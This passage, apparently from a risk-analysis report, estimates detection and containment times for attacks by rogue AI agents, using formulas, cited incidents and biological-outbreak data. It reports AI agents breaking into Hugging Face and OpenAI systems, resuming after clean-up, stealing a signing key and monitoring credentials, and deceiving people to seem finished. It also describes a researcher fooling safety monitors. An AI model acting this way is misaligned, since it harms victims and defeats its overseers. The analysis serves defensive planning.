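The conditions favoured the attacker, since OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off and no security team was responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, and that the network was smaller than most companies' networks. Even so, half a day looks like the right order of magnitude for a real network, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face took under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative access across several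 clusters.

Each of these speeds is useful for a different part of a damage estimate.

| Measurement | Role of AI | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's breakout time | Unknown share of cases | How soon harm can spread beyond the first machine |
| Mandiant's hand-off time | Not needed to explain the fall | How soon a minor break-in can become a serious attack |
| Anthropic's request rate | Most of the tactical work | Upper limit on actions per hour |
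| Sysdig's 113 seconds | Inferred from behaviour | Time to take data once the attacker has access |
| AISI's completion times | All of the work | Time to compromise a whole network when nobody responds |

None of these sources gives a general ratio between AI and human speed. Digital Today cites one AISI task that GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds and that could take a human expert about 12 hours, which makes the model about 70 times as fast. Because that ratio comes from a single task at which the model succeeded, the 100-fold increase in the following example is near the top of what the evidence supports and is best read as a stress test.

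### Detection per action and detection per hour

Suppose an attacker takes a actions per hour, and each does h dollars of harm on average. Once the defenders notice the attack, they need C hours to contain it.

In some cases detection depends on what the attacker does. Each action might trip an alarm with a fixed probability p, so the attacker takes 1/p actions on average before the defenders notice. Working faster brings that moment forward but does not change the number of actions that precede it. Expected damage is

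D = h/p + haC

In other cases detection depends on the clock. Somebody reviews the logs once a day, say, or a customer complains when the monthly bill arrives. If the defenders take T hours to notice the attack however active the attacker is, damage is

D = ha(T + C)

If an attacker takes 100 actions an hour and defenders detect one in every 5,000, they notice the attack after 50 hours on average and then need ten more hours to contain it. At $1,000 of harm per action, both formulas give $6 million in damage, but their results differ greatly when the attacker becomes 100 times as fast.

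| | 100 actions an hour | 10,000 an hour, detection follows actions | 10,000 an hour, detection follows the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 50 hours | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| Damage before detection | $5 million | $5 million | $500 million |
| Damage during containment | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $6 million | $105 million | $600 million |

If detection depends on how many actions the attacker has taken, almost all the damage occurs during containment. Defenders would have to contain the fast attack in six minutes instead of ten hours to keep the damage to $6 million. Detecting it even sooner would hardly help, since instant detection would still leave $100 million of damage. If detection instead depends on elapsed time, five-sixths of the damage occurs before detection, as it did at the slower speed.

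The $5 million is an average, and the actual damage varies widely by chance. If every action has the same independent chance of setting off the alarm, about one attacker in 20 completes at least 15,000 actions before being detected and does at least $15 million of damage.

Most organisations have both kinds of detection. If each works at a steady average rate and independently of the other, an analyst can combine them. Let q be the share of the defenders' chance of noticing the original attack that comes from the attacker's actions, and m the number of times faster the new attacker is. Detection time falls from T to

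T/(1 − q + qm)

Even if q is only 10%, a 100-fold increase in speed cuts detection time from 50 hours to about 4.6, and total damage is $146 million instead of the $600 million it would be if detection still took 50 hours. Published dwell times need the same adjustment. An analyst who applies a 14-day median unchanged to a fast AI attacker assumes that nothing the attacker does leads to earlier detection.

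Past incidents include both kinds of detection. The sustained activity of the spies who used Claude eventually led to their detection. Anthropic detected other incidents by reviewing its tests afterward, and more activity by the agent could not have made those reviews happen sooner. With periodic reviews, even a reviewer who misses nothing can't find an attack before the next review. If attacks start at random times of day, a daily review finds them after 12 hours on average, and the fast attacker in the example does $220 million of damage in total.

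Even when an action triggers an alarm, the response can still depend on how long the alarm waits for a person to read it, as at Hugging Face, where no alert paged the staff on call. An hour's wait costs the company in the example $100,000 if the attacker takes 100 actions an hour, and $10 million if it takes 10,000. For a faster attacker, an analyst should therefore shorten only the time until the alarm, not the time from the alarm until a person understands it.

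Greater speed also turns preventable damage into fixed damage. If no feasible response could stop the attack within its first hour, the fixed damage rises from $100,000 to $10 million. But a damage cap limits the effect of speed. Suppose the attacker runs out of targets after doing $20 million of damage. The slow attacker never reaches this cap, but the fast one reaches it after two hours, whichever kind of detection the defenders have. Speed then raises the damage from $6 million to $20 million, and containment helps only if it comes within those two hours.

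### When it pays to be fast

A very active attacker is often easier to notice, so the chance of detection per action may rise with speed. If it rises in proportion, each action at 100 times the speed is 100 times as likely to be detected, and the defenders notice the attack after 50 actions, or 18 seconds. The attacker has done only $50,000 of damage by then. But if containment still takes ten hours, the total is $100 million, far more than the slow attacker's $6 million, so slow containment makes a fast attack worthwhile even though it is conspicuous.

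Fast containment reverses this. If the defenders can stop any attack within a minute of noticing it, the fast attacker does about $220,000 of damage and the slow one about $5 million. With these numbers, the two do equal damage when containment takes 30 minutes. When containment is much faster than that, an AI system that works slowly and stays hidden does more damage, and the damage before detection again makes up most of the estimate. The 30-minute figure assumes that detection rises in proportion to speed, which nobody has measured for AI attackers.

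An analyst should be careful not to assume that one attacker can be as fast as a noisy attack and as hard to detect as a quiet one. AISI notes that its earlier test networks had neither active defenders nor penalties for setting off alerts, so the models had no reason to slow down. Combining GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours with the 122 days for which a typical spy goes unnoticed would describe an attacker that ignores the risk of detection in a monitored network. The combination is reasonable when nobody is monitoring, as in the break-ins that Anthropic found months later in its own test records.

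### What does not speed up

An attack can go only as fast as its slowest steps allow. If a share w of its time goes on waiting that the attacker cannot shorten, then doing everything else m times as fast speeds up the whole attack by a factor of

1/(w + (1 − w)/m)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If an attacker originally spent a tenth of its time waiting and now does everything else 100 times as fast, it finishes about nine times as fast. If waiting took up half the time, it finishes only about twice as fast.

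The two AI-run intrusions contained waits of this kind. In the attack that Sysdig recorded, the 48-minute pause took up most of the 69 minutes, so even an agent that worked instantly would have made the attack only 1.4 times as fast. In one stage of the espionage campaign that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. If Claude had done four hours of work 100 times as fast, it would have finished in 2.4 minutes and then waited ten minutes for approval, making the whole stage only 20 times as fast. A rogue AI would not need an operator's approval, so it would avoid this particular wait.

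Other delays would remain, because much of what an attacker wants depends on people, banks or machinery. A person may take a day to answer a fraudulent message, or may refuse the request, as the software maintainer did in AISI's incident. Some bank transfers take days to settle. Heating a furnace or filling a tank takes the same time whoever controls the equipment.

AI systems can already reach industrial controls in simulations. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved *Cooling Tower*, an AISI test of this ability, in 3 of 10 attempts. After an attacker reaches the controls, the damage rate depends largely on the plant. A factory that loses $1 million per idle hour loses money at that rate whether the attacker took five minutes or five days to shut it down. A faster attacker only starts those losses sooner, so multiplying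 them by the attacker's speed would be a mistake.

A wait can delay harm without reducing the damage rate. An AI system that writes to 10,000 people at once still has to wait for their replies, but it waits for all of them at the same time. The money may start to arrive a day later and then arrive quickly. The delay works like Schwartau's protection time, and it can help defenders more against a fast attacker than a slow one.

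Suppose each action in the example is a fraudulent transfer of $1,000, and the bank can reverse any transfer within 24 hours. The slow attack lasts 60 hours, so the defenders recover the transfers from the last 24 hours and lose $3.6 million. If detection depends on the number of actions, the fast attack lasts 10.5 hours, and the defenders recover everything. If detection depends on elapsed time, the fast attack also lasts 60 hours, and they lose $360 million.

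Attackers can avoid some of these delays by choosing different targets. According to CrowdStrike, the largest single theft on record was $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, which can be transferred without a bank. An analyst should therefore count a delay only if the attacker has no quicker way to do comparable harm.

### What parallel copies change

An AI system can also raise its damage rate by running many copies. If 100 copies each take 100 actions an hour, together they take 10,000, as many as the single fast attacker. The damage is the same only if the copies face the same defenders, or if the first victim to notice the attack immediately warns all the others.

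Suppose each copy attacks a different company, and detection depends on how many actions the attacker takes. If the companies share no information, each takes 50 hours to notice the attack and ten to respond, and each loses $6 million, for a total of $600 million. If the first company to detect an attack immediately alerts the rest, the first alarm comes after half an hour on average and the total falls to $105 million. Sharing the warning saves $495 million even if no company gets better at detecting attackers or faster at stopping them.

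If the copies in a rogue AI attack run on the developer's own machines, the developer may be the only defender able to see all of them. In the espionage campaign, for example, Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude against all of its targets, and it notified the affected organisations. A developer cannot see copies that have moved to other people's computers.

Copies aimed at the same target bring smaller gains because they duplicate each other's work. If an attacker had started all 12 of AISI's GPT-6.2 Astra runs at once, its first success would have come after about 5.3 hours, compared with 15.4 for a typical single run. That is about three times as fast, and it would have cost roughly $600 if all the copies had spent money at the same rate until the first finished. This rough estimate assumes that the copies would not have interfered with each other or set off more alarms together.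 Copies that exchange what they learn could do better.

The number of copies can also be a poor guide to how many actions an attack involves. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel on 7 July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (2026), in *OpenAI内部，AI建立了三代“文明”*. Investigators recovered only about 320 actions an hour on the busiest day from the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, which is less than one per agent even if only half of them were active. The record is incomplete, but an estimate based on 100 actions an hour from every agent would have been 70,000 an hour.

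Money is unlikely to limit the number of copies. Based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost on AISI's network, one copy costs about $11 an hour, so 100 copies would cost about $1,100 an hour. The attackers in the example do $10 million of damage in that time. A rogue AI that runs on its developer's computers pays nothing, and one that escapes might steal what it needs. In June 2026 Sysdig observed an automated hacking tool that ran on other people's AI models without permission. The supply of suitable hardware is a firmer limit. An analyst can estimate how many copies the AI system could run on the machines it can reach, and use that number to cap the damage rate.

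## Estimating how long it takes to stop an attack once it is noticed

Defenders may need anything from an hour to several months to stop an attack after noticing it. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, OpenAI began stopping its runs after five and a half hours, and the organisations in IBM's study took an average of 64 days to contain a breach. These figures don't establish how long a different defender would need against a different attack, but an analyst can estimate that by listing the steps of containment, judging how long each would take and identifying which can happen at the same time.

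The current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, lists the response steps in order (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). Responders verify that an incident has occurred and judge its urgency, bring in extra staff or more senior managers if necessary, and establish what happened and how far the attacker got. They then contain the incident, remove the attacker's remaining access and restore normal operations. The guidance gives no times for these steps, so estimates have to come from past incidents.

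Nelson and colleagues define "containment" as preventing an incident from spreading. They place deleting malicious software and disabling stolen accounts in a later step, eradication. A damage estimate also has to include the time needed to remove every foothold the attacker could still use, so a published containment time may be too short for this purpose.

### Which steps can overlap

The table gives a plausible timetable for an AI attacking from its developer's own computers. The times are illustrative.

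| Step | Can begin once | Time needed | Finished, from the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | The alert sounds | 30 minutes | 0.5 hours |
| Reach someone with authority | The alert is confirmed | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Find the source | The alert is confirmed | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Stop the workloads | Source found, order given | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Isolate affected systems | Source found, order given | 1 hour | 3 hours |
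| Revoke credentials | Source found, order given | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Find and remove other copies and footholds | Source found | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Confirm that activity has ceased | All other steps finished | 4 hours | 16 hours |

This would be a fairly quick response. The 30 minutes for confirming the alert is the target OpenAI set itself after the July attack. During that attack, OpenAI took almost 13 hours from the alert to delete an administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon. If an analyst has already counted the time spent confirming the alert as detection time, it should not be counted again here.

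The steps would take 21.5 hours if done one after another, but overlapping them cuts the total to 16. The attacker loses its last foothold after 12 hours, so the final four hours of checking don't add to exposure, although the defenders don't yet know that the attack is over.

The 12 hours is the time needed to confirm the alert, find the source and search for footholds, which must be done one after another. All other steps finish sooner. Halving the search time would therefore cut containment time to seven hours, but revoking credentials twice as fast would not shorten it.

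Steps outside this chain can still affect the damage. Suppose the attack does $1 million of damage an hour, 90% of it through the running workloads and 10% through footholds elsewhere. The defenders stop the workloads after 2.5 hours, so the damage after the alert is $2.5 million plus 9.5 hours at $100,000, or about $3.5 million. Multiplying the full rate by 12 hours would give $12 million. If the person with authority is asleep and takes six hours to reach instead of one, containment time is still 12 hours, but the workloads run for seven hours and the damage more than doubles, to $7.5 million. An analyst should therefore estimate when the damage rate falls as well as when it reaches zero.

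Organisations can decide before an attack who has the authority to shut systems down. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may have to approve drastic measures such as shutting down a critical service, and they recommend a written policy naming the roles that can disconnect or shut down equipment. OpenAI had to clarify this after the July attack, and now plans to define who can pause an AI system's activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. However, clear authority does not guarantee a quick shutdown. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

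### When containment has to start again

A partial shutdown may only delay an attacker that can copy itself. If defenders remove 99% of the copies and the remaining 1% double every six hours, the attack returns to its original size in about 40 hours.

Even an attacker that doesn't multiply can return through an opening the defenders missed. Let C be the hours that one attempt at containment takes, f the chance that the attempt fails, and R the hours that pass before anyone notices the attacker is back. If every attempt has the same chance of failing, the attacker remains active after the first alarm for an expected

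C + (f/(1 − f)) × (R + C)

hours, leaving out any time when it is locked out. When OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet after the early-July clean-up, 276 hours passed before the next alert. With that figure for R, a 12-hour response and a one-in-five chance of failure, the expected time is 84 hours. A modest chance of failure can thus matter much more than the speed of the response, mainly because defenders who think they have dealt with an attack may take a long time to notice its return.

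Stolen credentials are one way for an attacker to regain access after being removed. On 13 July, agents took the signing key of an OpenAI server, the secret it used to mark credentials as genuine. Anyone with that key could create new administrator credentials, so deleting the agents' accounts would not have kept them out. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in storage that anyone on the system could read, and used it. Responders who revoke credentials therefore also have to replace anything the attacker could use to make new ones.

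OpenAI's early-July clean-up failed partly because responders acted before they knew how far the problem extended. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the implications for containment were "not yet understood" when testing resumed. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an attack continue indefinitely on targets nobody has checked.

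But waiting until the attack is fully understood is dangerous too. Responders sometimes let an intruder continue in a controlled environment to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues caution that the intruder may use the delay to break into other systems. A sensible compromise is to stop the known workloads at once, preserve the records, and keep the wider system closed until the search is finished. OpenAI did the first two on 5 July, when it took the server offline and kept a copy of its storage, but it restarted its cyber evaluations two days later.

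The search can stall if the defenders' AI tools block their requests. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attack events with commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready. An estimate for a defender without one should allow days for the log analysis.

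Confirming that an attack has ended is harder if the attacker has reached the monitoring system. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker that can switch off sensors can make a continuing attack look finished, so defenders need some evidence from systems the attacker never reached, such as an internet provider's traffic records.

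### An AI on its developer's own computers

Containment should be easiest when the AI runs on machines its developer owns, because the developer can read the AI's records and cut its power without asking another company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether an AI could resist attempts to stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents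 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR's reasons concerned the agents' abilities, their motives and the safeguards around them. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an AI would need to survive a determined search. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or seem to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

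The safeguards were of mixed quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned these attacks in notes the monitors could not see. If the monitors had read those notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do difficult tasks.

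This reassurance depends on monitors correctly interpreting what they read, and the monitors Anthropic tested after the Mythos 5 break-in would have missed the break-in. The assessment was also limited as an independent check because the companies could withdraw without outsiders knowing and could redact confidential information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

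METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. The July attack provides some evidence before then. Hundreds of agents resumed their unauthorised activity after a limited clean-up, but once OpenAI treated the matter as a serious incident, it stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones in about a day. This fits METR's conclusion, but it is weak evidence about an AI that resists being shut down, because these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. A reasonable estimate for this case is one hour to one day to stop the main workloads and up to ten days, the time OpenAI took, to find the last version of the model. The upper end should be longer for models much more capable than those METR studied.

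### An AI on rented or stolen computers

Once an AI is running on other people's machines, its developer has to identify the owners and persuade them to act. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance on what their cloud and internet providers may do in an emergency, including whether a provider can switch off a service on its own initiative. These agreements cover a provider's own customers, so a developer whose AI has rented a server under a false name may have no agreement with the server's owner.

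A victim can contain an attack quickly while the attack continues against somebody else. The agents in the July attack were running on OpenAI's computers. They also stored stolen credentials and attack tools in an account belonging to a user of another company's service, relayed traffic through a Modal customer's machine, and passed results through public text-sharing sites. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them from running. After it locked them out on 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and had taken over a research cluster there by 19 July.

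The victim may also be the first to learn where an attack comes from. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and to take seriously any complaint of an attack coming from the organisation's own machines. Such a complaint could be the fastest way for an AI developer to find the source.

When an attack runs on machines from many providers, the time it takes to stop it depends on the slowest provider. Suppose each of 20 providers has a 90% chance of shutting down its copy within a day, and they respond independently. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a 90% chance of removing every copy within a day, each provider would need about a 99.5% chance of shutting down its copy in that time. If a surviving copy can rent or steal more machines, it can replace the copies that other providers have shut down.

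Nobody has published a record of containment times for runaway AI systems on rented computers. Hugging Face's containment time of at most 14 hours can serve as the low end, since it included asking Modal for help. IBM's average of 64 days to contain an ordinary breach is a cautious high end, though some breaches take much longer.

### An AI spread across countries

When a rogue AI has copies in many countries, no single company or government can order all of them shut down. Gruetzemacher proposes responding to attacks of this size in stages, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating internationally. Each stage reaches more of the AI's machines but also affects more machines that people depend on.

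The most drastic proposals would affect most of the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and sending specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and at short notice, but complained in an interview with Vox that people present such "wild options" as viable. Even if one of them worked within hours, it might do more damage than the attack, and an estimate would have to include that damage.

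A slower but less destructive response requires governments to agree on what they are facing. Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran the same crisis exercise four times with about 50 participants in total, roughly a third of them current or former US officials. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world.

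The players found that the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they had to identify the source before much of the containment could begin. While they investigated, governments could isolate data centres that might be compromised and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, which made sense in either case. The one-week delay was part of the scenario and not a finding, but it is a reasonable low estimate for an attack that several governments have to identify together.

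| Where the AI is running | Who has to act | Step likely to take longest | Containment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's computers | The developer | Finding every version and foothold | 1 hour to 10 days |
| Rented or stolen computers | The developer, victims and many providers | Getting the slowest provider to act | 14 hours to 2 months |
| Computers in many countries | Governments and companies that may not trust each other | Agreeing on the source and the response | A week or more, possibly never |

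Only the first range is based on incidents in which a developer shut down its own AI. The third is a judgement about an event that has not happened, so it should get very little weight in an average.

### What emergency plans are missing

Several groups have tried to establish who would act in such an emergency. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), says AI developers should prepare fast and flexible containment measures, write rules for escalating an incident and practise them. It says governments should agree on a definition of lost control, share information, track computing power and consider making developers report incidents. The report found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves responders to argue about it during the attack.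 It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale that could serve as a threshold. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed AI systems, level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence that an AI is using concealment as a strategy, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale could help governments decide when to prepare. It would be less useful to an engineer with an unexplained alert, because some levels depend on patterns across many incidents, and by level 5 it may be too late to contain the attack.

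The players in RAND's exercises wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out. The government would depend on private companies for information about the AI and for shutting down many of the machines, some of them made abroad. These are the opinions of people in two-hour exercises, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, also finds no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but this does not show how quickly Chinese authorities could shut an AI down.

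Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a playbook for loss of control, written by Stix and colleagues. Its main advice is to prevent loss of control by keeping AI systems out of high-stakes settings where possible and limiting what they can reach and do. It also calls for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. Limiting an AI's permissions would shorten containment too, because there would be fewer credentials to revoke and fewer places to search.

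Chatham House suggests using existing institutions to coordinate responses across borders. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its arrangements for coordinating in a crisis to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that affect several countries. Neither would need a new treaty. This might save days of negotiation, but somebody would still have to persuade the owners of the machines to switch them off.

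### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and the EU have all adopted rules on reporting serious AI incidents.

| Jurisdiction | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU, code of practice under the AI Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

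The EU's figures come from a code that companies sign voluntarily. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay".

Attacks can unfold faster than any of these deadlines. The agents at Hugging Face took under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative access across several clusters, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to compromise AISI's test network. The deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident, not when the attack begins. OpenAI's July alert came six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out, so even a report filed within the hour would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

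A duty to report also doesn't require a developer to contain the attack. Stix and colleagues describe California's law as expecting developers to identify and respond to incidents as well as report them, but the 15-day limit applies to the report, so a developer could meet it while the AI was still running. Reports can shorten an attack if the agency that receives them warns other potential victims in time. Against attackers this fast, the warning would have to go out within hours.

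## Estimating detection and response times for a biological release

If a rogue AI helped to release a disease, switching the AI off would not end the damage, because infected people would go on infecting others. This later harm counts as tail damage, but it can grow for months and become nearly all of the damage. The outbreak therefore needs to be timed separately from the AI. Detection time runs from the first infection until health authorities recognise the outbreak. Response time, which replaces containment time, runs from then until public health measures bring transmission under control, meaning that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average and new infections start to fall. The AI's own detection and containment times still matter if it could cause further releases.

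### How long outbreaks take to come to light

The longest record comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which publishes reports of serious outbreaks. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) analysed these reports for 1996 to 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public report. Delays shortened over the period. In MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, one of Chan's co-authors put the median time to discovery at 30 days in 1996 and 14 days in 2008.

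Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the record to 347 outbreaks. The median time was 20 days to discovery, 32 to a public report, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a WHO report. Discovery took a median of 5 days in the WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 in Africa. Improvement had slowed since 2010. The improvement is hard to credit to the stricter reporting rules the WHO introduced in 2007, because the largest before-and-after difference appeared when Kluberg and colleagues split the record at 2005.

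The 20-day figure is too short for most damage estimates. Kluberg and colleagues dated discovery to the earliest of many possible events, including a patient's visit to a hospital or doctor, and a doctor can treat the first patient without suspecting an outbreak. The 32 days to a public report is a safer measure of when somebody recognized the outbreak. The sample also poorly represents a new respiratory virus, since 93 of the outbreaks were cholera and only three were SARS. The first SARS outbreak took much longer than the median to be reported. It began on 16 November 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, and China reported it to the WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days later.

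### The 7-1-7 target

Under the 7-1-7 target, a common standard since 2021, public health agencies should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete seven early response actions within another seven days. The WHO has adopted it as a goal, and several countries have measured their performance against it.

| Where and when | Events | Median days to detect | Detected within 7 days | Met all three targets |
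|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–22 | 41 | 6 | 54% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 134 | 6 | 72% | – |
| Cambodia, January 2023 to July 2025 | 58 | 6 | 62% | 48% |

The first row comes from *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023), and the second from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026). *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers Liberia, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* covers Cambodia.

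These times are much shorter than the WHO's, partly because they are counted from a later point. For a disease that is always present in a country, emergence is the day cases rise above their usual level, and by then the outbreak may be weeks old. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system. Most of the events also involved diseases that health workers already knew, such as measles, Lassa fever and mpox. Even so, the most common obstacle to detection that Bochner and colleagues found was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of 41 obstacles). They would be even less likely to suspect a disease nobody has seen before.

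Slow cases can also be missing from the data. Liberia had 138 events in the period but could not score four of them, mainly because its laboratories lacked the supplies to confirm mpox and yellow fever and had to send samples abroad. In the five-country study, officials chose which events to review. The slowest detection among those events took 157 days.

Agencies can complete all seven actions and meet the target while infections are still doubling. The actions include sending out investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up a body to coordinate the response. Bochner and colleagues report a median of eight days to complete them, so that figure is a lower limit on response time.

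### Converting infections into days

When records of similar outbreaks are scarce, an analyst can estimate detection time from the growth of the outbreak itself. Suppose that health authorities notice an outbreak once it has reached N infections, and that infections double every d days from a single case. Detection then takes

d × log₂ N

days. Ten doublings turn one case into 1,024, so if infections double every four days and detection needs 1,000 of them, it takes about 40 days.

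| Doubling time | Days to reach 100 infections | Days to reach 1,000 | Days to reach 10,000 | Growth in one further week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 times |
| 4 days | 27 | 40 | 53 | 3.4 times |
| 6 days | 40 | 60 | 80 | 2.2 times |

With a four-day doubling time, surveillance that needs only 100 infections instead of 1,000 gains 13 days. Halving the number needed gains just four.

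A faster-spreading disease reaches the threshold sooner, but the outbreak is the same size at that point. Most of the difference in damage arises afterwards. If infections double every d days and the response takes R days to control transmission, N infections grow to about N × 2^(R/d). Starting from 1,000, a four-week response allows about 25,000 infections if they double every six days, 128,000 if they double every four, and 645,000 if they double every three.

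N has to include infections that nobody has detected yet. Patients fall ill some days after infection and reach a hospital later still. If the patient who finally alarms a doctor was infected ten days earlier, an outbreak that doubles every four days has grown almost sixfold since then. An analyst who sets N to the number of infections on the day that patient was infected should add the ten days to detection time.

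### Checking the method against COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan identified the first cluster of COVID-19 in late December 2019. Two groups have since estimated when the virus began spreading. Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, combined 583 virus genomes from China with simulated outbreaks. They estimated that the first infection happened around 4 November if a case that newspapers dated to 17 November was genuine, or around 17 November if the first real case was on 1 December. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, used dates of symptoms instead of genomes, with the first case on 10 December. They estimated that the first infection happened on 28 November, with a range from 2 November to 9 December.

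The formula roughly agrees with these estimates. Pekar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by the start of January, and their simulated outbreaks doubled every 4.1 days. Growing from one infection to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or 41 days, which puts the first infection around 21 November, between the two groups' estimates.

The early weeks are less regular than the formula implies. In Pekar and colleagues' main scenario, only about nine people had caught the virus by 1 December, 27 days after the first infection, whereas smooth doubling would have produced nearly 100. The typical infected person passed the virus to nobody and a few infected many, so early growth depended heavily on who caught it first. About 70% of the simulated introductions died out. Forty days is a middle value, and the actual time could easily be two weeks longer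 or shorter.

In Wuhan, far more people were infected in the weeks after the outbreak was discovered than in the weeks before. Jijón and colleagues estimate that about 63,400 people had caught the virus by 19 January, the day before officials first publicly stated that it spread between people and four days before the authorities closed off the city. The estimate for the start of the month was 1,000, so about 98% of the infections up to 19 January happened after doctors had found the first cluster. The two figures come from different models, but the gap between them is too wide for that to change the conclusion. Recorded cases gave little idea of the scale because they included only about 5% of infections.

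### Earlier warning from sewage and aircraft

Infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor, so testing sewage can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. The review *SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Genomic Surveillance* (2023) cites US research in which sewage measurements predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. If an outbreak doubles every four days, it is 3.4 times smaller when responders act one week earlier and 128 times smaller when they act four weeks earlier. However, these lead times come from testing for a virus that was already known.

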